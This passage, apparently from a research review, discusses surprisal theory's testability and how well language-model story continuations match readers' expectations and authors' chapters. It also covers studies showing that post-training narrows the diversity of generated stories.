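Cotterell argues that nothing can refute surprisal theory until someone restricts which models can be used to test it, because some model fits practically any pattern of reading difficulty. If one model fits reading times badly, a researcher can always try another.

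Cotterell compares it to the slogan "survival of the fittest". If fitness just means reproductive success, the slogan means that those who reproduce most reproduce most. Philosophers of biology solved this by defining fitness as a tendency to survive that depends on an animal's body and surroundings, which biologists can study without counting its offspring. Cotterell thinks surprisal theory once had a similar independent standard, because researchers could identify the right model by how well it matched written text, without using reading times. The poor fit of larger models has removed that standard. He wants researchers to replace it with established facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

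Yoshida and colleagues tested this worry with sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", which people at first take to mean that the girl fed a lamb. At "remained" they have to reinterpret the sentence, because somebody fed the lamb to the girl. The standard test, which *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) also uses, estimates from ordinary sentences how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time, then applies that rate to the misleading ones. If surprisal explains all reading difficulty, the same rate should work for both. It fails badly with ordinary models. One word after "remained", the smallest GPT-2 predicted only 7% of the slowdown that people showed.

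Yoshida and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on human reading times for such sentences. The fine-tuned model predicted 73% of the slowdown on new sentences with different verbs. The apparent evidence against surprisal theory was therefore evidence only against the original GPT-2. Yoshida and colleagues warn that the theory may be impossible to refute in practice if researchers can train models however they like.

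People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and the usual explanation is that they have to remember the reporter for longer. In their results, fine-tuning on sentences like these captured at most 22% of the difference and mostly worsened predictions for ordinary text. Cotterell replies that the result only shows what one training method can achieve, and that a suitable model exists in principle.

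Cotterell also anticipates the objection that we should expect readers to predict as well as their mental limits allow, so the poor fit of very large models reveals those limits. He accepts this only if researchers name the limits beforehand, since otherwise they could excuse any failure by citing some limit.

The other objection is that no theory is testable on its own. Newton's F = ma, for example, can't be tested until someone specifies the forces. Cotterell responds that physicists fix their laws of force in advance and test them on new phenomena. They found Neptune this way, after inferring its existence from oddities in the orbit of Uranus. The same method led them to look for Vulcan, a planet that was supposed to explain the orbit of Mercury but was never found. Cotterell thinks that fine-tuning models on reading times resembles the search for Vulcan.

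That comparison is somewhat unfair to Yoshida and colleagues, because their models did predict new data. After training only on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained", GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for a different construction, "The girl found the lamb remained", up from 9.6 before that training. The fine-tuned models also fitted ordinary stories better. Any particular model can fail such tests once its training is finished, but no experiment can refute the claim that some suitable model exists.

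Buxó-Lugo and colleagues raise a related complaint, that researchers treat models as interchangeable as long as they fit. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia correlated at 0.92, but the two models computed them in very different internal steps. Cotterell objects that this argument would count against any attempt to measure an abstract theory. The complaint matters less to a researcher who only wants a stand-in for human answers, but models that give similar probabilities for familiar sentences may still differ on unusual ones.

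Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also describe an error in Natural Stories, a widely used set of reading times. The original release paired each time with a neighbouring word, yet surprisal had fitted the data well. This may be partly because difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next, and many analyses allow for that delay. Even so, fitting the data was not a very demanding test if surprisal could appear to work with misaligned words.

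GPT-2 is popular partly because researchers selected it for how well it fits reading data. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues chose models of its size because of reports that it correlated best with measures of reading effort, and Nair and Oh used it because it was so common in the field. That selection gave GPT-2 an advantage over cloze data in Nair and Oh's comparison, although they also gave the cloze data some help by choosing the best of 36 ways to convert the answers into a predictor.

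Yoshida and colleagues propose two ways to make the theory testable. Researchers could restrict training, for example to natural text in amounts a person might encounter, or require evidence that readers' brains represent the competing interpretations of a sentence. Cotterell prefers to restrict memory, which has produced mixed results. He cites studies in which weakening a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a limit meant to resemble human memory made the fit worse.

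## How well generated continuations match what story readers expect

A cloze task works for single words but not for whole chapters. Researchers therefore either ask readers to predict one feature of what comes next, such as how happy the next chapter will be, or compare generated continuations with what the author wrote.

### Asking readers about the next chapter

Fong and colleagues recruited 263 people online to read two short stories each. After each of the first two chapters, readers divided 100 points among five descriptions of the next chapter, from "very negative" to "very positive", according to how likely each seemed. They did the same for arousal, from very low to very high energy. The descriptions were scored from 1 to 5, so someone who gave 20 points to "neutral", 50 to "somewhat positive" and 30 to "very positive" would have an expected valence of 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5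 = 4.1.

The stories contained 200 different chapters. For each of them, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of the chapter that might follow. The researchers averaged the ratings of these continuations and fitted a straight line to the readers' averages:

- readers' expected valence = 0.98 + 0.57 × average valence of the continuations
- readers' expected arousal = 1.44 + 0.56 × average arousal of the continuations

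A perfect match would have a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. If the continuations average 2 for one chapter and 4 for another, the first line puts readers' expected valence at about 2.1 and 3.3. A 2-point gap between continuations corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points among readers. The continuations come close when readers expect something gloomy but are too cheerful when readers expect something happy. Differences in wording may explain part of the mismatch, because the survey described valence as a property of words, while the rating prompt asked for the overall emotional tone.

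The lines account for 37% of the variation between chapters in expected valence (an R² of 0.37) and 30% in expected arousal. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the survey. About 13 people read each first chapter, but only two to four read each version of a second chapter, so one unusual reader could change an average a lot. This noise lowers R² but does not systematically change the slope.

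Fong and colleagues take the slopes as a sign that the model compresses the range of readers' expectations. Their own figures suggest otherwise, because

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of readers' averages / standard deviation of model's averages).

For valence, dividing the slope (0.57) by the correlation (√0.37 = 0.61) gives 0.94, so the readers' averages varied 0.94 times as much as the model's. For arousal, the ratio is 1.03. The two sets of averages therefore vary about equally from chapter to chapter. The slopes are below 1 because the continuations often don't match readers' expectations about which chapters will be happy or intense. Survey noise adds to the readers' variation, so the model's averages may vary more than the readers' true averages.

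The variation within each sample was much less useful. When Fong and colleagues used the variance of the 50 continuations to predict how unsure readers were, the slopes were 0.14 for valence and 0.08 for arousal. Neither differed significantly from zero, and R² was below 0.01 for both. The estimates are imprecise, so a modest relationship is still possible, but they do not support using the spread of a model sample to measure readers' uncertainty.

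### How much the current chapter gives away

Predicting that the next part of a story will be like the last may work, just as predicting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's works fairly well. Readers who have just finished a sad chapter, for example, may expect another one.

When Fong and colleagues added ratings of the current chapter's valence and arousal to the comparison, the slope for the continuations fell from 0.57 to 0.26 for valence and from 0.56 to 0.32 for arousal. Both slopes remained clearly above zero, so the continuations contain some information about readers' expectations that the current chapter's mood does not.

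The mood of the current chapter predicted the mood readers expected next better than the continuations did. Adding it to the continuations raised R² from 0.37 to 0.76 for valence and from 0.30 to 0.62 for arousal. Based on the published standard errors, ratings of the current chapter alone would account for about 70% of the variation in expected valence and 54% in expected arousal, almost twice as much as the continuations alone. For these stories, a researcher interested only in the expected mood could have had readers rate the chapter they had just finished instead of generating 50 continuations. The order of the questions may have strengthened this effect, since readers rated the current chapter before they predicted the next.

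Fong and colleagues used language models to write the stories. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 500 premises, each with a first chapter of about 250 words. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote 50 continuations of each, and the researchers chose 40 premises whose continuations covered a wide range of valence and arousal. Finally, GPT-4.1-mini wrote four versions of the rest of each story, with instructions to make the writing positive or negative and high or low in energy.

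A wide range is good for estimating a slope, but it raises R². Let b be the slope, V the variance of the model's averages and E the variance of the scatter around the line. Then

R² = b²V / (b²V + E).

If V were half as large and b and E stayed the same, the R² for valence would fall from 0.37 to 0.23. A set of novels that varied less in mood would therefore show a weaker match, even if the model represented their readers equally well.

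The instructions probably made the mood of each second chapter unusually obvious, and GPT-4.1-mini was continuing its own prose. Both may make the agreement better than it would be for human authors, although the comparison isn't circular, because the expectations came from people. The design is stricter in one respect than a test on published fiction, because the stories were new and the model could not have memorised them.

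The match also varied by genre. For valence, the slope ranged from 0.38 for science fiction, where it was marginally significant, to 0.67 for romance. With 40 chapters per genre, these differences could be due to chance.

### Comparing the continuations with what authors wrote

The rational-expectations check needs no survey. Fong and colleagues ran it on 8,399 chapters from 937 stories on the online platform, using continuations generated by GPT-4o-mini. All the chapters were published after the model's training cutoff. For each feature, they used the average score of the 50 continuations to predict the score of the author's actual next chapter.

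All 15 features had positive and highly significant slopes. With thousands of chapters, however, even a weak relationship is significant, and the features differed greatly in R²:

| Feature of the next chapter | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic speed (how quickly the text moves between ideas) | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| Valence | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Social conflict | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Tension | 0.67 | 0.25 |
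| Relatability of the characters | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Arousal | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Pacing | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Resolution or complication of the plot | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Circuitousness | 0.44 | 0.04 |

A low R² is not in itself a failure, because the author wrote only one of the many chapters that could have followed. Even a model that assigned every continuation its exact probability would have an R² below 1, but its slope would be 1. The slope of 0.35 for resolution is therefore more worrying than the R² of 0.04. When the continuations differ by 2 points in how far they complicate the plot, the real chapters differ by only 0.7 on average.

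The check can cover combinations of features, which is hard to do with a survey. For each of the 105 pairs of features, Fong and colleagues multiplied the two scores in each continuation, averaged the products and compared the average with the product for the real chapter. The slope was positive for every pair, with a median of 0.59.

The check cannot distinguish a forecast of the next chapter from a description of the story so far. A bleak story tends to stay bleak, so a program that repeated the mood of the current chapter would also have a positive slope. The regressions do not control for the current chapter, although doing so halved the slope for valence in the survey. The results for the platform therefore do not show how much the continuations add beyond the current chapter.

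There is only weak evidence that the check performs similarly to a survey. Fong and colleagues argue that it does because the slopes for valence (0.69 and 0.57) and arousal (0.62 and 0.56) were close, but those are only two features, and the studies used different models and very different stories. Their own comparison with direct elicitation, in which the model states percentages for the next chapter, is evidence against the claim.

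| Target | Feature | R² of continuations | R² of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' expectations | Valence | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Readers' expectations | Arousal | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Authors' next chapters | Valence | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Authors' next chapters | Arousal | 0.23 | 0.003 |

A researcher who chose a method by how well it predicted what authors wrote would have chosen continuations, which matched readers less well than direct elicitation did. Direct elicitation also had slopes closer to 1 in the survey, at 0.79 and 0.77. Some of its success there may be due to format, since the model and the readers answered nearly the same question, and both may have relied on the mood of the current chapter. Checking predictions against authors' text is useful for finding features that a model forecasts badly, but researchers studying readers should use readers' answers to choose between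 methods.

### Expectations and the wish to read on

If continuations capture what readers expect, they might also help explain why people keep reading. In the survey, after controlling for the current chapter, each additional point of expected arousal was associated with 0.20 more points of interest in the next chapter (on a five-point scale) when readers stated the expectation themselves, and 0.15 more when it came from the continuations. Readers were also about 8 percentage points more likely to choose to read the optional third chapter for each additional point of expected arousal, although the result for the continuations was only marginally significant. Expected valence made no clear difference.

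On the platform, chapters with calmer continuations received more votes and comments per read, the reverse of the survey result for arousal. Chapters with sadder continuations also received more. Fong and colleagues treat both sets of results as associations, and several differences could explain the reversal. Platform readers had chosen their stories, while survey readers were paid to read what they were given. People may also vote or comment for reasons other than wanting to read the next chapter. The share of readers who went on to the next chapter would have matched the survey question more closely, but authors often re-uploaded chapters, which reset the counts.

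Engagement is a poor test of how well a model's sample matches what readers expect. Readers might want more excitement in one setting and less in another, so even a perfect measure of their expectations could correlate positively or negatively with engagement.

### Predicting where a story will surprise people

Another test is whether the same parts of a story are hard to predict for both models and people. Underwood had GPT-3.5 read novels in passages of about 900 words, predict what would happen next and then summarise what did happen. He measured the error of each prediction by its embedding distance from the summary. He then made his own predictions for two novels he did not know, Josephine Johnson's *Now in November* and Saul Levinson's *Murder is Dangerous*, and measured their distance from automatic summaries in the same way. Over 51 passages, his distances correlated with the model's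 at 0.41.

The correlation means that Underwood and GPT-3.5 tended to make larger errors on the same passages, though their predictions may have differed. If he predicted a wedding and the model predicted a funeral, both would have been far off if the passage described a house fire. An odd summary could also make both predictions look less accurate. Underwood found that some books were easier for both to predict, so part of the correlation may come from a difference between the two novels. With 51 passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.62, which doesn't account for there being only one reader.

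Underwood also checked whether memorised books were easier to predict. Across 25 novels, he compared the average distance with GPT-3.5's accuracy at filling in missing names. If memorisation had helped, the distance should have been smaller for books where the model filled in names more accurately. He found no such pattern, and if anything a faint trend the other way, but he called the sample too small to settle the question. With 25 books, only a correlation of about 0.4 or stronger would have been statistically significant.

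He listed several other reasons for caution. Comparing one predicted sentence with one summary is crude, because readers may have a range of possibilities in mind. Unless prompted to speculate, a model may predict that the current action will continue. Passages of 900 words may be too short for the surprises that readers talk about, such as the murderer's identity. In a novel with several plots, the next chapter may leave out the current characters, making any prediction about them look wrong.

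In Underwood's most suggestive result, GPT-3.5's predictions for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* were less accurate at the ends of the original magazine instalments than at other chapter breaks, as one would expect if Conan Doyle ended instalments on cliffhangers. Underwood calls this example cherry-picked. He looked at seven serialised novels and did not see the pattern in all of them.

*Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used more listeners and a range of continuations. Two groups of 30 people each heard one story and moved a slider whenever their level of surprise changed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, received the same story one word at a time and generated 30 continuations at every step. The researchers averaged the embeddings of these continuations, measured the distance between that average and the embedding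 of the real text, and then averaged the distances over each event in the story.

With 20-word continuations, the correlation between this distance and people's surprise was 0.38 across the 61 events of one story and 0.69 across the 36 events of the other. With one-word continuations, it was 0.38 for the first story but −0.46 for the second, where one-word predictions tended to be closer to the text for events that listeners found more surprising. This supports using longer continuations for events, although two stories are too few to establish how strong the relationship usually is.

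Zhang and colleagues also used brain scans of 22 other people who had listened to the first story. They applied a model that predicts surprise from changes in the connections between brain regions, which they had developed on data from a learning task. Its predictions correlated with the listeners' ratings at 0.36, and with the distances for continuations of 10 and 20 words at about 0.32. The correlations for continuations of 1 and 30 words were weaker and not significant. The brain data thus support the same conclusion as the ratings, but they account for only about a tenth of the variation and come from one story.

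### Endings and culprits

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies surprises that take a whole story to build. After each sentence, one model wrote 100 possible endings, and a second model judged whether each ending matched what really happened. The study used the share that did not match as a measure of tension. On average, 77% of endings did not match for stories from *The New Yorker*, compared with 63% for stories by leading language models. In the last fifth of the text, the figures were 61% and 22%.

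Readers may not see the same difference. A language model may predict machine-written stories more easily than people do, and these were the only kind used in the human test. Five readers rated six of these stories for tension, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measure. With six stories, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. Sui and colleagues also had three readers judge whether 600 generated endings matched the real ones. The judging model agreed with the majority 68% of the time, while two readers agreed with each other 71% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can stand in for a human judge of matches. But neither test measured how readers thought the story would end.

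Detective stories are a convenient way to test whether generated continuations match readers' expectations, because there are only a few suspects. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) had people name the likely culprit as they read, and compared their guesses with those of a simulated naive reader, designed to take clues at face value. The table shows how often the people and the simulated reader were right, averaged over the course of the stories.

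| Stories | People | Naive simulated reader |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes | 75% | 66% |
| Agatha Christie's Hercule Poirot | 66% | 36% |

People and the simulated naive reader both did worse on Christie's stories, but the simulated reader's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points and people's by only 9. Only 11 of the stories had human answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they fit the idea that people who know the genre distrust an obvious suspect. In one Holmes story, "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the simulated reader did better than people, perhaps because people expected a twist. Across all the stories in the study, real and generated, the simulated reader's errors correlated only weakly (0.15) with how surprised people said they were. Prompting for a naive reader evidently produces a different stand-in from the "average reader" that Fong and colleagues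 asked for, and a study needs human guesses to determine which is closer to its audience.

Models that rate suspense directly are also imprecise. *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?* (Matlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated four classic psychological experiments with models in place of people. The models recognised which texts were meant to be suspenseful but misjudged how suspenseful readers found them. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) included a head-to-head test of a model's scores against readers' judgements, but the test used only pairs of continuations whose scores differed by at least 20 points, so it cannot show whether readers perceive a difference when the scores are closer.

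### How closely readers agree with one another

Whether a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings is good depends on how closely people agree with one another, so researchers often use this agreement as a benchmark. *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (2020), an early study of sentence-by-sentence suspense, reported near-human accuracy. *Echoes in AI* (2025) scored stories by comparing their plots with generated alternatives. These scores correlated with the average human rating more strongly than each rater's scores did with the average of the other three (0.38 to 0.49).

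Such comparisons favour the model, because an individual's ratings contain personal quirks that an average smooths out. Suppose that every rating is the sum of a shared response, with variance S, and a personal deviation, with variance E. Then, for a panel of k readers,

- correlation of one further reader with the panel's average = S / √[(S + E)(S + E/k)]
- correlation of a perfect predictor of the shared response with the panel's average = √[S / (S + E/k)]

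Suppose the variance particular to each reader (E) is four times the variance readers share (S), and the panel has ten readers. A typical reader outside the panel would then have a correlation of 0.38 with the panel's average, and a model that captured exactly what readers share would have a correlation of 0.85. A model with a correlation of 0.5 would beat the typical reader but still be far from capturing what readers share.

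A better yardstick is the correlation that a perfect predictor could reach. To estimate this limit, a researcher splits the readers into two random halves and computes the correlation r between the halves' averages. The reliability of the whole panel's average is then 2r/(1 + r), and the limit is the square root of that reliability. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the limit is about 0.87.

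*LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for such a comparison. In the study, 81 students at a university in Beijing read literary excerpts in Chinese, most of them translations. Each of the 39 excerpts had seven short segments, and an average of 11 students read each excerpt. After every segment, readers rated their own feelings from 1 to 9 for valence, arousal and dominance (how powerless or in control they felt). Three recent models rated each segment on the same scales, seeing only the text up to that point. The table shows typical correlations between the models' ratings and the readers' average over the seven segments.

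| Predictor | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pattern in the other 38 excerpts | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| List of words with emotional ratings | 0.26 | 0.25 | not available |
| One reader, compared with the others | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The first row shows why to distrust raw correlations. Arousal tends to rise over an excerpt, from an average of 5.0 after the first segment to 5.7 after the sixth. A predictor that uses only this pattern, and none of the excerpt's text, reaches a correlation of 0.47 for arousal and agrees with the group better than an actual reader does. GPT-5.6-sol's 0.61 should therefore be compared with 0.47, not zero.

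Ratings from the two halves of the panel correlated at 0.60 for valence and 0.41 for both arousal and dominance, which limits the correlation a model could reach with the panel's ratings to roughly 0.86 for valence and 0.76 for the other two. GPT-5.6-sol came fairly close to these limits, but some of its success on arousal did not require understanding the text.

### Testing whether a model follows the particular text

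Su and colleagues used several controls to separate the response to a particular excerpt from the general pattern. One combined position and the word list into a single predictor, fitted on the other 38 excerpts. All three models still predicted changes in valence and arousal from one segment to the next better than this predictor did, with correlations 0.17 to 0.33 higher. When the analysis allowed for chance differences between readers as well as between texts, the advantage for valence remained, but the advantage for arousal was no longer certain.

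They then subtracted this predictor from the readers' ratings (for dominance, only the effect of position) and compared the remainder with each model's ratings, once for the correct excerpt and once for each of the 38 others. The correlation with the correct excerpt was 0.45 to 0.57 higher than the typical correlation with a wrong one, so the models' ratings clearly reflected something specific to each text. Even so, the correct excerpt ranked first out of 39 in only 8% to 21% of cases, compared with 2.6% by chance.

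The most intuitive control includes only moments when readers' feelings moved by at least half a point against the usual pattern, for example when an excerpt became calmer where most become more intense. The models got the direction right for 69% to 76% of these changes in valence, 61% to 68% in arousal, and 53% to 67% in dominance.

Ratings can also correlate highly with readers' ratings and still be too high or too low overall. GPT-5.6-sol's ratings were too low by 0.7 points for valence, 0.4 for arousal and 0.7 for dominance. Its typical error for valence was 1.3 points, compared with 0.7 for the simple combination of position and word list. All three models' ratings were further from the readers' ratings than that combination was, even though they followed the ups and downs of valence and arousal better. Following the ups and downs matters more for a study of where a story turns darker,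 but a study that reports how dark readers find it has to correct the level of the ratings.

These results concern what readers felt at each point, not what they expected to happen next. The readers were also all students at one university, and the models' training data may have included some of the works. But the same controls would work equally well for studying anticipation. Readers would state what they expect from the next segment, and the model's continuations would have to predict those answers better than the position in the story and the mood of the segment just read. In the survey by Fong and colleagues, controlling for the mood of the segment just read was alone enough to cut the slope for valence by more than half.

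## When generated samples are too narrow or slanted

Fifty continuations can have the right average mood and still cover too small a range of moods. In the earlier example of five continuations, the sample had a variance of 0.5, and the real chapter lay 2 points, or 2.8 standard deviations, below its mean. Suppose readers expect the same average mood but their expectations are spread twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 0.71. The chapter is then only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, a chapter at least 2 points from the mean in either direction would turn up about one time in six with the readers' standard deviation, but only about one time in 200 with the model sample's.

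Other measures react differently. The raw deviation of 2 points stays the same. The average squared distance between the real chapter and the continuations equals the squared deviation plus the variance. This is 4.5 for the narrow sample and 6 for the readers' range, so without rescaling, the narrow sample makes the chapter look slightly less unusual. Dividing by the average squared distance between pairs of continuations, which is twice the variance, makes the chapter look more unusual instead, with 4.5 for the narrow sample against 1.5 for readers. In a 2015 model by Ely and colleagues, as Wagner and colleagues summarise it, suspense is the variance of the outcomes under the reader's beliefs, so the narrow sample would put suspense at a quarter of its true value.

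The factor by which generated samples are too narrow can change with the model and the kind of text. If it were the same for every sample, the texts in a study would stay in the same order and only the absolute figures would be wrong.

With enough books, a researcher can check the spread without asking any readers. The researcher ranks each real chapter among its fifty continuations, breaking ties at random. A chapter from the same distribution would rank lowest or highest about 4% of the time (2 of 51 positions). If real chapters varied twice as widely as the continuations, this would happen about a quarter of the time. Too many chapters at both ends suggest that the continuations are too narrow, while too many at one end suggest that they are slanted. The result applies to readers only if the range they expect matches the range that authors write.

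### What training does to the range

In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues pointed out that model answers cluster more tightly than people's. Fong and colleagues cite that work to explain why the spread of their generated continuations did not match readers' uncertainty. Newer studies attribute much of the problem to post-training.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from successive stages of its training. They took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had the four versions write five continuations from each cut. The first version was the base model, and the others came from three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which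 the model imitates example answers; preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers ranked by quality; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Continuations of the same opening varied less in style after training. Their variance fell to 83% of the base model's after fine-tuning and to about 40% after preference training. If mood narrowed as much as style, the same gap in mood, measured in standard deviations, would be about 1.6 times as large with the preference-trained model as with the base model.

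The base model's range was not right either. The table compares continuations of the *New Yorker* stories with what the authors wrote.

| Measure | Authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of the jumps between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
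| Variance in style across stories (authors = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model's continuations had too much conflict and too much variety in style, while the final model's had too little of both. Part of the change may come from the prompt, because the base model received only the story while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. The later versions all received the same instruction, so a difference in prompts does not explain the further narrowing between them. Three other model families also wrote less emotionally charged continuations after post-training.

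In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity in whole stories. They had 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 write 16 stories per prompt and estimated how many distinct stories each set amounted to, from 1 if all were identical to 16 if they had nothing in common. The base model's sets amounted to 6.9 distinct stories, and the sets from two post-trained versions amounted to about 2.6.

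Over the same training, one post-trained version's vocabulary became more varied, but its stories became more alike in meaning. Its score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting distinct words, an obvious test of variety, would have suggested that variety had improved.

Some of the base model's variety was probably bad writing, since a model acting as judge preferred the post-trained stories in over 97% of comparisons. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among right ones. The loss among right answers made up 83% of the total on one test of following instructions but only 38% on one programming test. Stories have no right answers to check against, so nobody knows how much of the original variety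 was worth keeping.

Post-training also makes each story more predictable word by word. Nik Khah and Bahreini (*Is the Judge Its Twin?*, 2026) had seven versions of two small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They measured the stories' surprisal with the base model from the other family. Surprisal per token was 7% to 9% lower in post-trained stories for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr, and almost all of the drop occurred during fine-tuning.

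For Zephyr, average surprisal fell from 2.11 in the base model's stories to 1.58 in the fine-tuned model's (in natural-log units). A human story scoring 2.11 would therefore look as predictable as the base model's stories but a third more surprising than the fine-tuned model's. Length can distort this comparison because the first words of any text are hard to predict. One story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2. Nik Khah and Bahreini corrected for this by placing the writing prompt before each story when computing surprisal.

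Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, may be one cause. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models were much worse at picking the better of two stories when a person had written the better one and a model had written the other. Training a model to raise such scores would push it towards typical machine prose. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training also makes a model favour predictable stories when it acts as a judge. They found almost no such shift, though with ten prompts they could not rule out one of about five percentage points for the pairs that differed most. Their finding is compatible with *StoryAlign*'s because their judges were general-purpose models, not reward models.

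Post-trained judges proved unreliable when asked which of two texts was more "creative". One version of Zephyr chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time. The same check is worth running before having a model rate novelty.

### Repeated names and plots

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four recent models for a story 20,000 times, without giving a topic. At least one of eleven words (three names, seven occupations and "lighthouse") appeared in 88% of the stories. Half the stories had a lighthouse and a quarter had someone called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

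The training data only partly explain this. Just 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3% in the fine-tuning data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice, but they have not tested this.

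A model has less room to fall back on its habitual names and settings when it continues a novel, because the earlier chapters have already fixed many of them. The habits can return wherever the text leaves something open, such as who a new character is. A simple test is to list the names, jobs and places that appear in the continuations but not in the prompt, then compare the lists for unrelated books. If a clockmaker appears in the continuations of both a war novel and a campus comedy, readers of either book were unlikely to expect one.

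Generated stories repeat plots as well as names. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared ten models with amateur writers on Reddit. For each of 44 prompts, they collected two stories from each model and two from people who had posted within 15 minutes of each other, which made copying unlikely. They then used an automatic method to decide which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third. The method agreed with human judges 82% of the time, and they used it for 53,240 such comparisons.

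When a model wrote the third story, the method chose a person's plot as closer to it than another model's only 9% to 17% of the time. Even when a person wrote the third story, the method chose the other person's plot only 31% of the time, so people's plots were usually closer to a model's than to each other's.

Model-written plots can be closer to human plots than human plots are to each other without being more humanlike, because they can vary less. Suppose that human plots scatter around a typical plot with variance V. The average squared distance is then 2V between two human plots, but only V between a human plot and the typical one. A model that wrote the typical plot every time would therefore come closer to a person's plot, on average, than a second person would, despite having no variety. For the same reason, choosing the model whose continuations are closest to the real text favours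 narrow samples, so the distances among the continuations need checking too.

### Less conflict and tidier endings

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used longer stories, averaging almost 5,000 words. A model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published human stories, and five other models wrote stories from these prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about the plot, characters, time and style of every story, including those it had written. The table shows some of the largest differences.

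| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

*CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters, also reports that models "play it safe" and tie up loose ends. A classifier that used only the narrative features in *StoryScope*, not the stylistic ones, scored 93 out of 100 at telling human stories from model stories. For stories by one model, Gemini, editing out clichés and overwritten passages lowered the score only from 95.5 to 93.9. Polishing the prose of generated continuations therefore leaves their plots recognisable as machine-made.

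The design may exaggerate some differences between model and human writing. The models wrote from a short premise, which the human authors never saw, and a writer who sticks to a short premise will produce fewer subplots. A model that continues half a novel already has subplots to work with.

The evidence that model-written stories are too cheerful is older and less consistent. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2024 in which model stories were uniformly more positive and less intense than human ones. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) scored relationships between characters in science fiction from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The averages were 0.24 to 0.66 for four models and −0.06 for human authors. However, the human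 stories came from Project Gutenberg, which holds mostly old books, so the gap may partly reflect when the human stories were written.

In the *New Yorker* continuations, the final model mainly replaced conflict and curiosity with neutral narration, while sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after fine-tuning. Gemini gave 88% of its stories in *StoryScope* a bleak, oppressive setting. So a researcher can't correct for a general cheerful slant by subtracting the same amount from every model's scores.

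A constant slant would do limited harm, because it cancels when a study compares one text with another. A pull towards a default does not cancel. Let r be the average that readers expect, d the model's default and k a number between 0 and 1. If the continuations average

m = d + k(r − d),

the error is m − r = (1 − k)(d − r), which grows with the distance between the readers' expectation and the default. With d = 3.5 and k = 0.5, a model sample is correct for a book whose readers expect 3.5. For a grim book whose readers expect 1.5, the continuations average 2.5, and a chapter exactly as grim as expected seems a full point too dark.

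Li and colleagues found that their final model's continuations were much more alike across three sources than the original stories were. Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity made up 41% of the original text in *The New Yorker*, 27% in the workshop stories and 23% on StoryStar. In the model's continuations, the shares were about 20%, 20% and 17%. A study that used this model to compare the sources would therefore find the *New Yorker* stories far more emotionally unexpected than the others, even if readers of all three had expected the emotions they encountered.

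### One plot for 236 countries

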